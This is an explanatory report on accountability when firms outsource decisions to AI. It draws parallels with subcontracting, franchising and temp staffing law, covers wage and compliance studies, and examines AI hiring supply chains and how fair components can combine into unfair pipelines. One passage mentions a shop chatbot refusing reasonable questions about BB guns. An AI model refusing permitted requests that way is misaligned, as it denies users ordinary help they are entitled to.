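# Outsourcing Decisions to AI and Organizational Accountability: Lessons from Subcontracting, Franchising and Joint-Employer Law

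## How firms split off work and decisions while keeping control

In fissuring, a firm moves work to outside businesses but keeps control of the result through standards, contracts and monitoring. The term comes from David Weil, a labor policy scholar who headed the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division under President Obama and analyzed the practice in his 2014 book *The Fissured Workplace*. In a large hotel, for example, one company may own the brand, another may own the building, a third may manage the hotel, and a staffing agency may employ the people who clean the rooms. The brand owner may employ nobody at the hotel, but its standards shape what everyone there does.

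The firm at the top of such an arrangement, the lead firm, sets the terms and takes much of the profit. When something goes wrong further down, such as an injury or unpaid overtime, it can often say that the people involved work for somebody else. Firms now hand over decisions in a similar way. An employer that once paid recruiters to read applications can license software to rank them, and landlords, insurers and hospitals can buy systems that assess tenants, claims and patients. In both arrangements, an intermediary, either a business or software, stands between the firm that benefits and the person affected.

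### Core business, shed work and "glue"

Weil breaks fissuring into three elements in Equitable Growth's *In conversation with David Weil*. The first is concentration on a core business. During the 1980s, capital markets pressed companies to identify what they did that customers and investors valued most, and to focus on it.

Companies then shed work, starting with tasks like payroll, accounting and publications, which outside suppliers usually did for less. Later they shed work closer to their core business. A firm that sheds a job pays another business a price for the work instead of paying an employee a wage, and it no longer has to manage the people who do it.

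Work that a firm hands to another company can still harm the firm's product. A dirty room damages a hotel's brand no matter who employs the cleaner. The lead firm therefore needs what Weil calls "glue": brand manuals, delivery specifications, contract terms, and information technology that makes it cheap to monitor other companies. This glue distinguishes fissuring from ordinary purchasing, in which an office, for example, buys paper without telling the paper mill how to run a shift.

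Weil sees nothing inherently wrong with specialization, and he grants that a company may hand the management of people to someone who does it better. Some firms do want to escape liability under workplace law, but he warns that anyone who sees only that motive will underestimate how hard outsourcing is to undo. A remedy that covers only deliberate evasion will miss firms that outsource for ordinary commercial reasons and lose responsibility as a result.

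Subcontracting is the simplest form. A lead firm hires a business to perform a task, and that business may hire others. Goldman and Weil (2021), in *Who's Responsible Here?*, describe hotel and grocery companies that hire a contractor for cleaning, which then uses smaller businesses to supply workers for particular buildings or shifts. Each company in the chain needs to make a profit, so margins shrink toward the bottom, where labor is one of the few costs a company can still cut. Mining and garment making relied on this layering before the 1930s, but by their account it has now spread from a handful of industries to most of the economy.

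In franchising, the lead firm licenses its brand to separate businesses, which run the restaurants or hotels and pay royalties on their revenue. Samantha Schwartz, a Harvard law student, writes on the blog OnLabor that the contract fixes so much of the operation that franchisees control their profit mainly through what they spend on labor.

A temp agency splits the employer's role more directly. The agency hires and pays the worker, while the client tells the worker what to do each day and pays the agency a fee. Some hotels combine these arrangements. The management companies that took over franchised properties often turned to staffing agencies because, Weil says, they did not want to be the employers either.

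### Control after employment: the Dynamex drivers

Dynamex, a nationwide same-day courier, kept a great deal of control over its drivers after it stopped employing them. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), the company treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when management concluded that converting them all to independent contractors would save money. The drivers then had to provide their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls, maintenance, liability insurance, taxes and workers' compensation cover.

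Dynamex continued to find the customers and set the prices they paid, and it negotiated each driver's pay. Its dispatchers assigned on-demand deliveries at the company's sole discretion and did not promise how many a driver would get. Drivers who rejected a delivery without prompt notice had to cover any resulting loss. On-demand drivers had to buy a Nextel phone so the company could reach them. Dynamex generally expected drivers to wear its shirts and badges, which they bought themselves, and for some customers they had to put decals on their vehicles. The company could drop any driver without cause on three days' notice.

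The drivers were also usually free to choose their days and routes, hire other people to make deliveries, and carry parcels for other couriers. Goldman and Weil place them in a grey area between independent contracting and traditional employment, and call the company's practice "hardly unusual."

Charles Lee, who drove for Dynamex for 15 days, sued in April 2005 on behalf of drivers like himself. He alleged that they did essentially the same work in the same way as before 2004, but without overtime pay and other protections. California's highest court ruled in April 2018, thirteen years later. It decided only which legal test applied to the claims under the state's wage rules and that the drivers could pursue those claims as a class.

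### Two roles for AI

AI can play two different roles in such arrangements. It can be an intermediary that makes or shapes decisions about people on a firm's behalf, such as whom to interview, which claim to pay, or which tenant to accept. It can also be an instrument that a lead firm uses to direct workers it does not employ.

Schwartz gives examples of AI as an instrument. A call center in Colombia, whose clients include Amazon, Uber and Apple, installed cameras in the homes of its remote workers. An AI model scans the video for breaches of work rules and sends managers images of any it finds. It also marks workers as idle when they stop typing and clicking for too long. The call center adopted the system because some clients asked for it. In trucking, cameras in the cab monitor the driver's face for signs of fatigue and distraction.

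Schwartz argues that fissuring and monitoring technology reinforce each other, because fissuring creates demand for tools that monitor at a distance, and better tools let firms shed more work. Weil had already identified cheap monitoring as part of how lead firms keep control of the work they split off, and named Uber as the most technologically advanced case. Schwartz supports the feedback loop with examples, not measurements, so its size remains uncertain. The technology can also work against the lead firm, because a system that issues instructions can leave a record of them. Schwartz urges lawyers to present algorithmic direction as evidence that the lead firm controls the workers.

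The same system can both direct workers and make decisions about them. A delivery app directs drivers when it assigns them trips. If it also cuts off drivers whose ratings fall too low, it is making decisions about them, and a driver who wants to contest such a decision is in much the same position as a job applicant or a tenant.

### A rejected applicant and the three senses of accountability

Suppose a woman applies for an office job by uploading her résumé to the employer's website one evening, and by morning she has an automatic rejection email. The employer licenses the screening software from a vendor, which runs a third company's language model inside the product. The model scores the résumé, and the vendor's rules turn the scores into a ranking. The employer is the deployer, the firm that uses the system to decide about people, and it chose the cut-off below which nobody reads an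 application.

Real hiring systems often have more parts than this. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review the research on AI hiring and analyze the rules that govern it in the European Union, New York City and Colorado. They describe pipelines in which different suppliers provide the program that extracts facts from a résumé, the ranking algorithm and the infrastructure. An extraction program that shows no bias on its own may still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and cut-off. The paper explains how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

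The applicant may lose accountability in three senses, and losing one does not mean losing the others.

*Legal liability* is a person's or company's duty to answer in court and pay for harm. If software screens out an applicant because of her age or race, she needs a defendant whom the law holds responsible.

*Explanation* means that someone can tell her why she failed. The employer knows its cut-off but may not know what produced the score. The vendor knows its ranking rules but may know little about how the model works, and the model's developer may never learn that she applied.

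*Repair* is the ability to correct the decision, both for her and for the next applicant. The employer could have a person read her résumé tomorrow, but it probably could not fix a fault in the model, which would keep affecting applicants to every other employer that uses the product.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies the companies that jointly build and supply AI systems. It similarly distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Damages compensate the applicant, but they do not get her an interview or, by themselves, change the software.

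The Dynamex drivers were fighting over liability, whereas the problem in the hiring case is explanation. Dynamex's own dispatchers decided who got which delivery, so the company could have explained those decisions, and it could have started paying overtime at any time. In hiring, Sharma and Molamohammadi find that liability tends to stay with the employer, because discrimination law assumes that employers control hiring from end to end. But the employer cannot see how the tool works, and often gets a high-level summary from the vendor instead of detailed documentation. On their account, an applicant can have a clear defendant and still get no reason for the decision. Liability might, however, improve explanations over time, since an employer that expects to pay for a bad tool has grounds to demand better documentation before it signs the contract.

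### Software is not a legal person

A subcontractor, unlike an AI system, is a legal person with duties of its own. It must pay its workers, a regulator can fine it, and an injured person can sue it. When a hotel company blames its cleaning contractor, the contractor can be held liable, even if it has little money. An AI system has no duties or assets and cannot be sued, so the firm using it can shift responsibility only to another company, such as the system's vendor or the model's developer.

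In agency law, the body of rules on when one person's acts bind another, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot be an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" outside the scope of the job, but DeMott points out that the user of a malfunctioning program cannot avoid liability this way under agency law, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction.

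A Canadian tribunal applied much the same reasoning to Air Canada's chatbot, which had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission," and held the airline liable. In 2025 California passed a law barring a related defense. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

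Neither development makes the user of software liable for everything the software does. Under California's statute, defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability. Moffatt had to show negligence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and McCarthy Tétrault's commentary suggests that an airline with evidence of careful training and testing might have argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

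Some scholars doubt that AI can continue to be classed as a "tool." Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the legal sense, but also cites writers who would treat a computer like a human agent when its user relies on it as one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (presented on Legal Theory Blog, 2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI is a "mere tool." They argue that liability must ultimately attach to human beings or to entities that the law already recognizes.

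Legislators could make AI systems legal persons, but the US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws that deny them that status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticizes the laws as premature. Claudio Zucca examines how personhood would change incentives in *Personhood for AI Entities*, which Legal Theory Blog (2026) posted in November. Because AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, their owners could divide an activity among many of them and give each very little capital. An injured person would then face something close to a subcontractor that is legally liable but has no money to pay.

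Under current law, the rejected applicant faces three companies, each a legal person that can be taken to court. Responsibility may still get lost among them, because one supplier can know of a risk that the others don't, or a risk can arise only when several suppliers' products interact. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this "accountability fragmentation." Lawmakers and courts have spent decades on a similar problem in fissured work, trying to make lead firms answer for businesses that they control but do not own. Does AI let firms diffuse responsibility in the same way? Which of the remedies for fissured work would still work when the intermediary is software?

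## What subcontracting and franchising did to wages, safety and compliance

Economists know more about what fissuring does to pay than about what it does to accountability. A worker can earn less after her job moves to a contractor without anyone breaking a law or escaping a duty, so we cannot tell from wage studies alone whether fissuring reduced accountability.

### Pay

Janitors and security guards are useful for studying outsourcing because the same person can do much the same job either for the company that occupies a building or for a contractor. *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (Dube and Kaplan, 2010) used data from 1983 to 2000 from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. It counted janitors as outsourced if their employer was in the building-services industry, and guards if theirs was in protective services.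 Over the period, the outsourced share rose from about 16 to 22 percent of janitors and from 40 to 50 percent of guards.

Outsourced janitors earned an average of $7.89 an hour, compared with $9.22 for those in-house. Outsourced guards earned $8.50, compared with $10.84 in-house. Some of this gap reflects differences between the workers. For example, outsourced guards had less schooling. After the researchers adjusted for education, age, race, location, union membership and part-time work, the gap shrank to under 5 percent for janitors but stayed close to 20 percent for guards.

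Contractors might also attract workers who are less capable in ways the survey does not record. To check this, Dube and Kaplan followed people who were interviewed twice, a year apart, and had moved between in-house and contractor jobs in the same occupation. Among these people, the wage penalty for contractor work was about 7 percent for janitors and 11 or 12 percent for guards. Unrecorded differences in skill therefore seem to explain part of the wage gap for guards and none of it for janitors.

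Finance and manufacturing, which pay well, bought a disproportionate share of these services, so outsourcing by low-paying industries is unlikely to explain the wage penalty. The penalty grew slightly once the researchers took the clients' industries into account. Clerical workers at the same contractors had no comparable wage loss. Outsourced janitors also had worse benefits, with 24 percent receiving health insurance through their employer, compared with 49 percent of in-house janitors.

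Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2016), in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing*, came closer to observing outsourcing as it happened. They used German social security records, which show where nearly every private-sector employee works each year, to find groups of workers who left a large employer together and appeared the next year at a separate business that provided the same service. If a bank's kitchen staff all moved to a new catering establishment and the bank did not replace them, it had probably outsourced its cafeteria. They found around 1,000 such events in food, cleaning, security and logistics. The workers usually kept doing the same job, most likely in the same place. Over ten years, their wages fell by around 10 percent compared with those of similar workers whose jobs stayed in-house.

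Some employers pay all their staff a premium over what they could earn elsewhere, because of union agreements, shared profits or a sense of fairness within the firm. In Germany, an establishment that paid its other staff 10 percent more also paid its cleaners, guards, cooks and drivers about 8 percent more. Workers who moved to a contractor lost this premium, and that loss accounts for the whole fall in their wages. Outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics alone accounts for about 9 percent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

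French workers lost a similar amount, mainly through reduced working time. Godechot and Lojkine (2026), in *Cutting hours through outsourcing*, traced 4,558 workers through 764 outsourcing events in cleaning, catering and security. Their annual earnings fell by about 10 percent and had not recovered seven years later, but hourly pay barely moved. They lost 1 to 1.5 hours of work a week and 3 to 10 days a year. Women and migrants lost more than men and people born in France.

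Interviews with managers, workers and union representatives help explain the lost hours. Contractors compete for a site on price, and they often bid low by promising the same service in fewer hours. The remaining staff then have to work faster, and service quality drops. French collective agreements require a new contractor to take over the workers at a site it wins, but a "mobility clause" lets contractors reassign workers across large areas, which makes it easier to cut hours at any one site.

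Outsourcing can lower pay without anyone breaking the law. A bank that pays its kitchen staff above the market rate can legally end that premium by hiring a caterer. The staff would lose it even if courts held the bank liable for every violation the caterer committed. In most of these studies, then, the fall in pay measures income moving away from workers and provides little evidence about accountability. Mexico was an exception, according to research that Godechot and Lojkine summarize. Firms there outsourced to avoid a law that required them to share profits with their employees, and when the country banned the practice in 2021, pay rose for the workers whom firms brought back in-house.

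### The case that outsourcing is efficient

Contractors can be cheaper for reasons other than low pay. Goldschmidt and Schmieder note that they may have specialized skills or technology that would be costly for a client to acquire, and that they give flexibility to firms whose needs change during the year. In *Who's the Boss*, a report from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, Ruckelshaus grants that some outsourcing is an efficient way to produce goods and services, while some is an explicit attempt to evade legal obligations.

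A franchise owner keeps the restaurant's profit and so has more reason to supervise it closely than a salaried manager does. Alan Krueger found in 1991 that low-level managers at company-owned fast-food restaurants earned about 9 percent more than those at franchised ones, and he attributed the difference to weaker supervision at the company-owned ones. Another study found that franchised businesses gave their employees more formal training than independent businesses of similar size in the same industry. Yelowitz (2021), in *Myth vs. reality in franchising*, rejects Weil's view of the sector as inaccurate and warns of the consequences for its roughly 8.4 million US workers.

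Some workers gain too. Godechot and Lojkine cite a study of Turkey in which high-skilled workers earned more after outsourcing, while low-skilled workers earned less. After Brazil lifted a ban on outsourcing in 1993, firms fired older in-house security guards, who suffered lasting losses, but younger guards got work with contractors. *New Business Structures Creating Organizational Opportunities and Challenges for Work Disability Prevention* reports that many temporary workers in Europe move into a permanent job within two years, although up to a quarter become unemployed.

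The efficiency defense of outsourcing is strongest where a contractor brings something the client lacks. It is weaker where cafeteria staff do the same work for less money, since part of the client's saving comes out of their pay. The French findings raise a further doubt, because a hospital that pays less for fewer hours of cleaning may be getting less cleaning rather than more efficient cleaning. But neither study measured the contractors' productivity, so there may also be real efficiency gains.

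### Wage violations in franchised restaurants

Unpaid wages are better evidence about accountability than low wages, because the law sets a minimum that everyone must meet. Fast food offers a good comparison because the brand owner runs some of a chain's restaurants and franchisees run the rest, with the same menu and sign.

In *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?*, Ji and Weil (2009) examined 1,768 federal investigations at outlets of the twenty largest US fast-food chains between 2001 and 2005. About 40 percent found a violation of minimum wage or overtime rules. Franchised outlets owed workers an average of $1,022 more per investigation than company-owned outlets did. After controlling for brand, location, size and local competition, the researchers estimated the difference at $4,265.

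People often quote the larger figure, $4,265, but it cannot be the typical difference in what investigators found, because the average outlet in the study owed only $1,350. The figure comes from a Tobit model, a statistical method for data with many zeros, which treats outlets that owe nothing as if they owed varying amounts below zero. The direction of the result is more secure than its size. Brand owners held only about 5 percent of the investigated outlets, or roughly 90 restaurants, and investigators chose outlets where workers had complained or where they expected to find violations, not a random sample. *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (Ji and Weil, 2015), the journal version of the study, still concludes that franchised outlets complied far less often.

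Ji and Weil attribute the gap mainly to reputation. If one restaurant damages the brand, sales may fall across the chain. The brand owner bears much of that loss, while a franchisee with two outlets bears very little. Royalties also give franchisees less reason to comply, because they share extra sales with the brand owner but keep whatever they save on wages. The franchise agreements left compliance with wage law to the franchisees, and the franchisors did not explicitly monitor it or punish violations.

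A study of restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles, which Ji and Weil discuss, supports this account. Franchised outlets used to score worse than company-owned outlets of the same chain. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grades in the window, and the difference disappeared. Once customers could judge each restaurant separately, a franchisee could no longer rely on the chain's reputation. Customers have no similar way to see whether a restaurant pays its cooks overtime.

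The restaurant industry has a simpler explanation. It says franchisees are small business owners who probably cannot afford a labor lawyer, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Both explanations fit Ji and Weil's finding that all but the very largest franchisees owed much more than company-owned outlets, because a franchisee with many restaurants has more to lose if the brand suffers and can also pay for legal advice.

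In Ontario, the pattern was weaker and varied by industry. Easton, Noack and Vosko (2021), in *Are franchisees more prone to employment standards violations than other businesses?*, analyzed 13,897 workplace inspections carried out over six years. Unlike Ji and Weil, they compared franchised brands with all other businesses, because the records did not reliably show which of a brand's outlets belonged to the brand owner. Inspectors found violations at 69 percent of franchised workplaces and 64 percent of the others. Among workplaces with a violation, 62 percent of the franchised ones had broken a rule about money, such as overtime or vacation pay, compared with 55 percent of the rest. In hotels and food service, franchised brands were no more likely than other businesses to break the rules overall, but were more likely to break the rules about money.

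Franchising was not worse for workers on every measure. The median amount owed was C$696 at franchised brands and C$905 elsewhere, and employers in both groups paid in full in about 92 percent of cases. After statistical adjustment, franchised brands were less likely to pay, especially when they owed little, but in the raw figures most workers whose cases reached an inspector were paid back. Responsibility for the violation fell on the franchisee and usually not on the franchisor, whose terms had narrowed the franchisee's choices.

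### Injuries

Research on injuries is less conclusive. *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety* cites increasing evidence that US temp workers get hurt more often than people in standard jobs. *New Business Structures* says only that some studies find a greater risk.

National statistics cannot settle the matter, partly because a temp works for two companies. US employers must log injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, but temp agencies and their clients are often confused about which of them should record a temp's injury. As a result, the national injury survey does not count these injuries accurately. The companies also don't have to explain an injury that neither of them records, and a safety manager who reads the log will not learn from it.

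Compensation claims offer a partial substitute. *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing* describes about 1,500 claims a year by temp workers in Illinois between 2007 and 2012, most of them for injuries that kept people off work. The claimants earned about half as much as workers hired directly. But their claim rate is hard to compare with that of permanent staff, because official counts show how many temps are working at one time, and many more pass through those jobs over a year.

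A higher injury rate among temps would not by itself show that divided responsibility causes accidents, because temps may do more dangerous jobs and are often new to the site. OSHA considers them at special risk because new workers are the least likely to know a workplace's hazards. The staffing arrangement contributes to that inexperience, though, when it moves workers to a new site every few weeks.

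Contracts between staffing agencies and their clients suggest how coordination might fail. Peoplelink, a staffing agency, makes its client mainly responsible for training workers on the site's hazards, and forbids the client to put them on ladders more than six feet off the floor or let them operate unprotected machinery. The floor supervisor who assigns the work may never have seen the contract, and the agency, which knows the limits, may have nobody on site.

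### Who controls a temp worker: 32 contracts

Contracts like Peoplelink's are hard to obtain because US staffing agencies do not have to publish them. For *Presuming Justice for Temp Workers*, Elmore, Griffith and Pandya (2025) found 32 in court files. Research assistants searched for commercial lawsuits involving each of the fifty largest agencies supplying blue-collar workers, as listed by a trade publication, and looked for contracts in the exhibits. The contracts date from 2004 to 2022 and cover nine of the ten largest agencies. At least two team members read each contract and recorded which powers it gave the client.

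| What the contract gives the client | Yes | No | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main or sole supervision of the workers | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Duty to set specific safety procedures | 27 | 1 | 4 |
| Duty to keep records of hours or wages | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| Some role in hiring | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Right to remove a worker without the agency's approval | 22 | 1 | 9 |

Twenty of the 32 contracts nevertheless state that the client is not an employer, or that the agency is the only one. The other 12 do not specify whether the client is an employer. A CoWorx Staffing Services contract calls the agency the "sole employer/manager" of the workers, but requires it to replace a worker immediately if the client asks, unless doing so would be illegal. PeopleReady, another large agency, states that it "will not supervise" the people it sends.

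The evidence of client control is stronger for supervision and removal than for hiring. Fewer than half of the contracts give the client a part in hiring, and that part can be limited to asking for a stricter background check. Safety duties are also an imperfect sign of control, because a company has reasons to protect anyone who enters its premises. Still, in most of these contracts the client directs the daily work and can send a worker away, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by a boss.

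The contracts in the sample surfaced in lawsuits, so they may differ from contracts that never cause a dispute, and they all came from large agencies. Elmore and colleagues expect large agencies to be more careful about the law than small ones, which would mean the sample understates how often contracts wrongly deny that the client is an employer. That is plausible, but they could not test it. The contracts also show what clients were allowed to do, which may differ from what they did.

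This study bears more directly on accountability than the research on pay does. It shows companies keeping an employer's powers while denying, in the same document, that they are employers. Such a denial is not legally decisive, and courts often disregard it, but workers may have to litigate for years first. The researchers therefore propose that courts presume joint employment when the contract lets the client supervise the workers. Their data do not show how many workers lost a claim, or never made one, because of such a denial.

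### Why confused workers rarely complain

Elmore and colleagues open with a February 2020 interview with Samuel, a Haitian warehouse worker in New Jersey. He had problems with his schedule and hours, which the warehouse's supervisors controlled. He saw no use in complaining to the warehouse because he worked for the temp agency. He also saw no point in joining forces with his coworkers there, because he thought the union was for the warehouse's own employees.

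Samuel's mistake left him with nobody useful to complain to, because he believed that the warehouse, which could have changed his schedule, owed him nothing. The agency was his acknowledged employer but did not run the shifts, and Elmore and colleagues expect agencies to refuse to bargain over conditions they have left to the client. Even a worker who understands the arrangement may keep quiet, because in most of the 32 contracts the client can have a temp removed without the agency's consent, and the worker may then earn nothing until the agency finds another placement.

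Elmore and colleagues call this confusion widespread, but neither a single interview nor their study of contracts can show how common it is. It could have serious consequences because US labor law depends heavily on workers to report violations or sue over them. Government inspectors visit too few workplaces to make up for violations that workers don't pursue. In Ji and Weil's data, federal investigators reached about 0.76 percent of the big chains' outlets each year, including those visited because of a complaint, which is an average of about one visit per restaurant every 130 years.

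Where investigations start with complaints, workplaces whose staff do not know whom to complain about will tend to look more law-abiding in the compliance figures than they are. Easton and colleagues avoided some of this bias by excluding individual complaints and counting only inspections, but about 22 percent of those inspections resulted from a complaint.

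## How an AI-mediated decision is divided among companies

Temp workers usually know the names of both the agency and the client, even if they misunderstand what each one owes them, but the woman whose résumé failed overnight knows only the employer. Researchers also have trouble finding out who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents to identify about 9,700 organizations involved in AI, from chip makers to the firms that use finished products. Their map leaves out deals that companies do not announce.

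### Following the résumé

A fuller chain runs from a data supplier to the model's developer, the vendor, an integrator and finally the employer. The integrator connects the vendor's product to the employer's systems. Someone at each company makes choices that affect the applicant's score or what happens to it.

The data supplier chooses which documents or past hiring records to include in the training data and how to label them. If the records come from companies that rarely hired women over fifty, a model trained on them may learn to score such women lower. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that companies often reuse a dataset while knowing little about the choices behind it. The supplier can correct its data, but the correction doesn't help an applicant until the developer retrains the model.

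The model developer decides how to train the model and which requests it should refuse. The developer can see its test results and the faults it has found, but it may not know that a customer uses the model to rank office staff. It can change the model, though a change may affect every product built on it. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop's chatbot that refuses reasonable questions about BB guns because the developer considers the topic unacceptable.

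The vendor decides which details of a résumé count, how the model's output becomes a score, and what the default cut-off is. It can also write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each résumé. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in language models, points out that every company in a chain can add such instructions, and that deployers and users often don't know what the others have added. The vendor can change its own instructions and scoring rules, usually for all its clients at once.

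The integrator decides which fields carry over from the application form and what happens when one is blank. A lost field could lower an applicant's score, even though these choices hardly look like hiring decisions. Either the employer or the vendor could find the error by comparing her form with the data that reached the model, but neither has much reason to check.

The employer writes the job requirements, accepts or changes the default cut-off, and decides whether anyone reads the résumés below it. It can see these choices and change them at any time. Its recruiter works from the software's list and can overrule the ranking, but is unlikely to consider an applicant who isn't on the list.

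### Two real hiring systems

Outsiders rarely see how a working system divides these choices. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

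The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers followed pymetrics's advice and treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, although some clients sorted applicants into finer bands. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely to consider the 42 percent that scored below 0.5.

Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, leaves more of the work to people. Its analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue for suitable job seekers and send shortlists to employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022 and described what the agency could not see at each stage.

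| Stage | Who makes the choice | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A procedure for checking the requirements |
| An analyst takes the vacancy | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| Analyst picks search keywords | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| Platform searches and ranks | Vendor and analyst | Access to the matching rules and any tests of them; a record of the filters used |
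| Platform returns profiles | Vendor | A record of the people left out |
| Analyst makes a shortlist | Analyst | A record of the reasons |
| Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Data on what happened to the shortlist |

The agency's overall figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43 percent of women reached a shortlist, compared with 9.45 percent of men. Galdón-Clavell found this gap in five years of records without seeing the vendor's rules, but could not tell how much of it came from the mix of candidates, the platform's filters or the analysts' judgment. The data contained nothing on candidates' skills or experience, which might explain part of the gap.

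### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly and may know whom those businesses deal with, but often knows nothing beyond that. The horizon therefore depends on the company's place in the chain. The employer knows its vendor and perhaps the name of the model inside the product, but probably not who supplied the training data. The data supplier knows the developer but may never hear of the employer.

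A company can also know a supplier's name without knowing what the supplier did. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this undermines risk assessment, on which many AI laws and proposals rely. Judging the risks of a hiring tool requires knowing both how the developer built the model and how the employer uses it. The developer cannot foresee all its customers' uses, and the customers usually cannot examine the model or its testing. The chain can also change from one decision to the next, because suppliers update their models and software may send data to different services depending on what it finds.

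*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft, applies this reasoning to banks, online platforms and other regulated firms in the UK and the EU. Regulators expect these firms to manage the risks of their AI, but a supplier may keep what it knows confidential or may not realize that it has created a risk. A firm could ask for the information when it negotiates the contract, but it may not know what to ask for. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to companies that build on those models, but a developer probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The paper analyzes rules and does not survey firms, so it cannot show how often firms ask for such information and fail to get it.

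The horizon also limits the explanation the rejected applicant could receive. A vendor cannot probe a licensed model as thoroughly as one it built, so it may have to rely on the developer's account of how the model works. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) finds that explanations built on other companies' explanations can become increasingly inaccurate along the chain.

### How fair parts can make an unfair whole

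Even if every company tested its own part honestly, the parts could discriminate in combination. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for a job, and the employer interviews only those who pass two vendors' tools. One tool favors long service and the other favors recent certificates. When tested on all 200 applicants, each tool passes 50 men and 50 women, so both vendors can truthfully report that their tools pass men and women at the same rate. But if all 50 long-serving men hold recent certificates and only 25 of the long-serving women do, the employer interviews 50 men and 25 women.

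The certificate tool's vendor could discover the problem by testing its tool only on people who had passed the long-service tool, but it would need the other vendor's results.

Computer scientists have proved general results of this kind. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. They showed that the whole process may be unfair even if each stage meets a standard of equal opportunity, although under some conditions it is fair. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) used a different standard, that similar individuals are treated alike. They found that there is no limit to how unfair a pipeline can be, even with just two stages that are each fair alone, and that simple audits miss the unfairness. Designers can prevent it, but only if the design of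 one stage takes some account of another, which will be hard for companies that keep their methods secret from each other.

In an April 2026 study, Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the suppliers of an AI hiring system may use different definitions of fairness. A program that extracts facts from résumés might ignore race and sex, while a ranking program might aim to select equal shares of each group. The employer might then choose a cut-off to satisfy the US four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. Each part could meet its own standard while the combined system discriminates. Sharma and Molamohammadi searched three academic databases for research on AI hiring, but did not test a working system.

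Even if someone detects the discrimination, they argue, no company can identify the cause, because each sees only its own part of the system. The company legally required to fix the system may also lack the technical ability to do so. As a result, no company has both the information and the control needed to ensure that the whole system is fair.

A fictional case in the study shows how ordinary business events could make this worse. Eighteen months into an employer's contract with a hiring software vendor, the vendor buys the company that developed the software's matching model. The version in use differs from the one described in the original fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the software is screening out certain groups, nobody can tell whether the problem began before or after the takeover.

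Sharma and Molamohammadi also say that no single company could audit the integrated system, even if all of them cooperated. Their claim is more convincing for finding the cause of a disparity than for detecting one. An employer that knows its applicants' race, sex and age can compare who applied with who got an interview, even if it can't trace what happened in between.

Bommasani and colleagues did something similar for the vendor's own stage, with pymetrics's cooperation. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But about 11 percent of positions, when tested separately, showed a significant disparity against Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. Researchers from pymetrics had previously published only the aggregate comparison.

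These figures are incomplete because about 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race and the data ended with the vendor's recommendation, before employers decided whom to hire. They still show that a vendor can measure much more than it reports.

### Who could put a failure right

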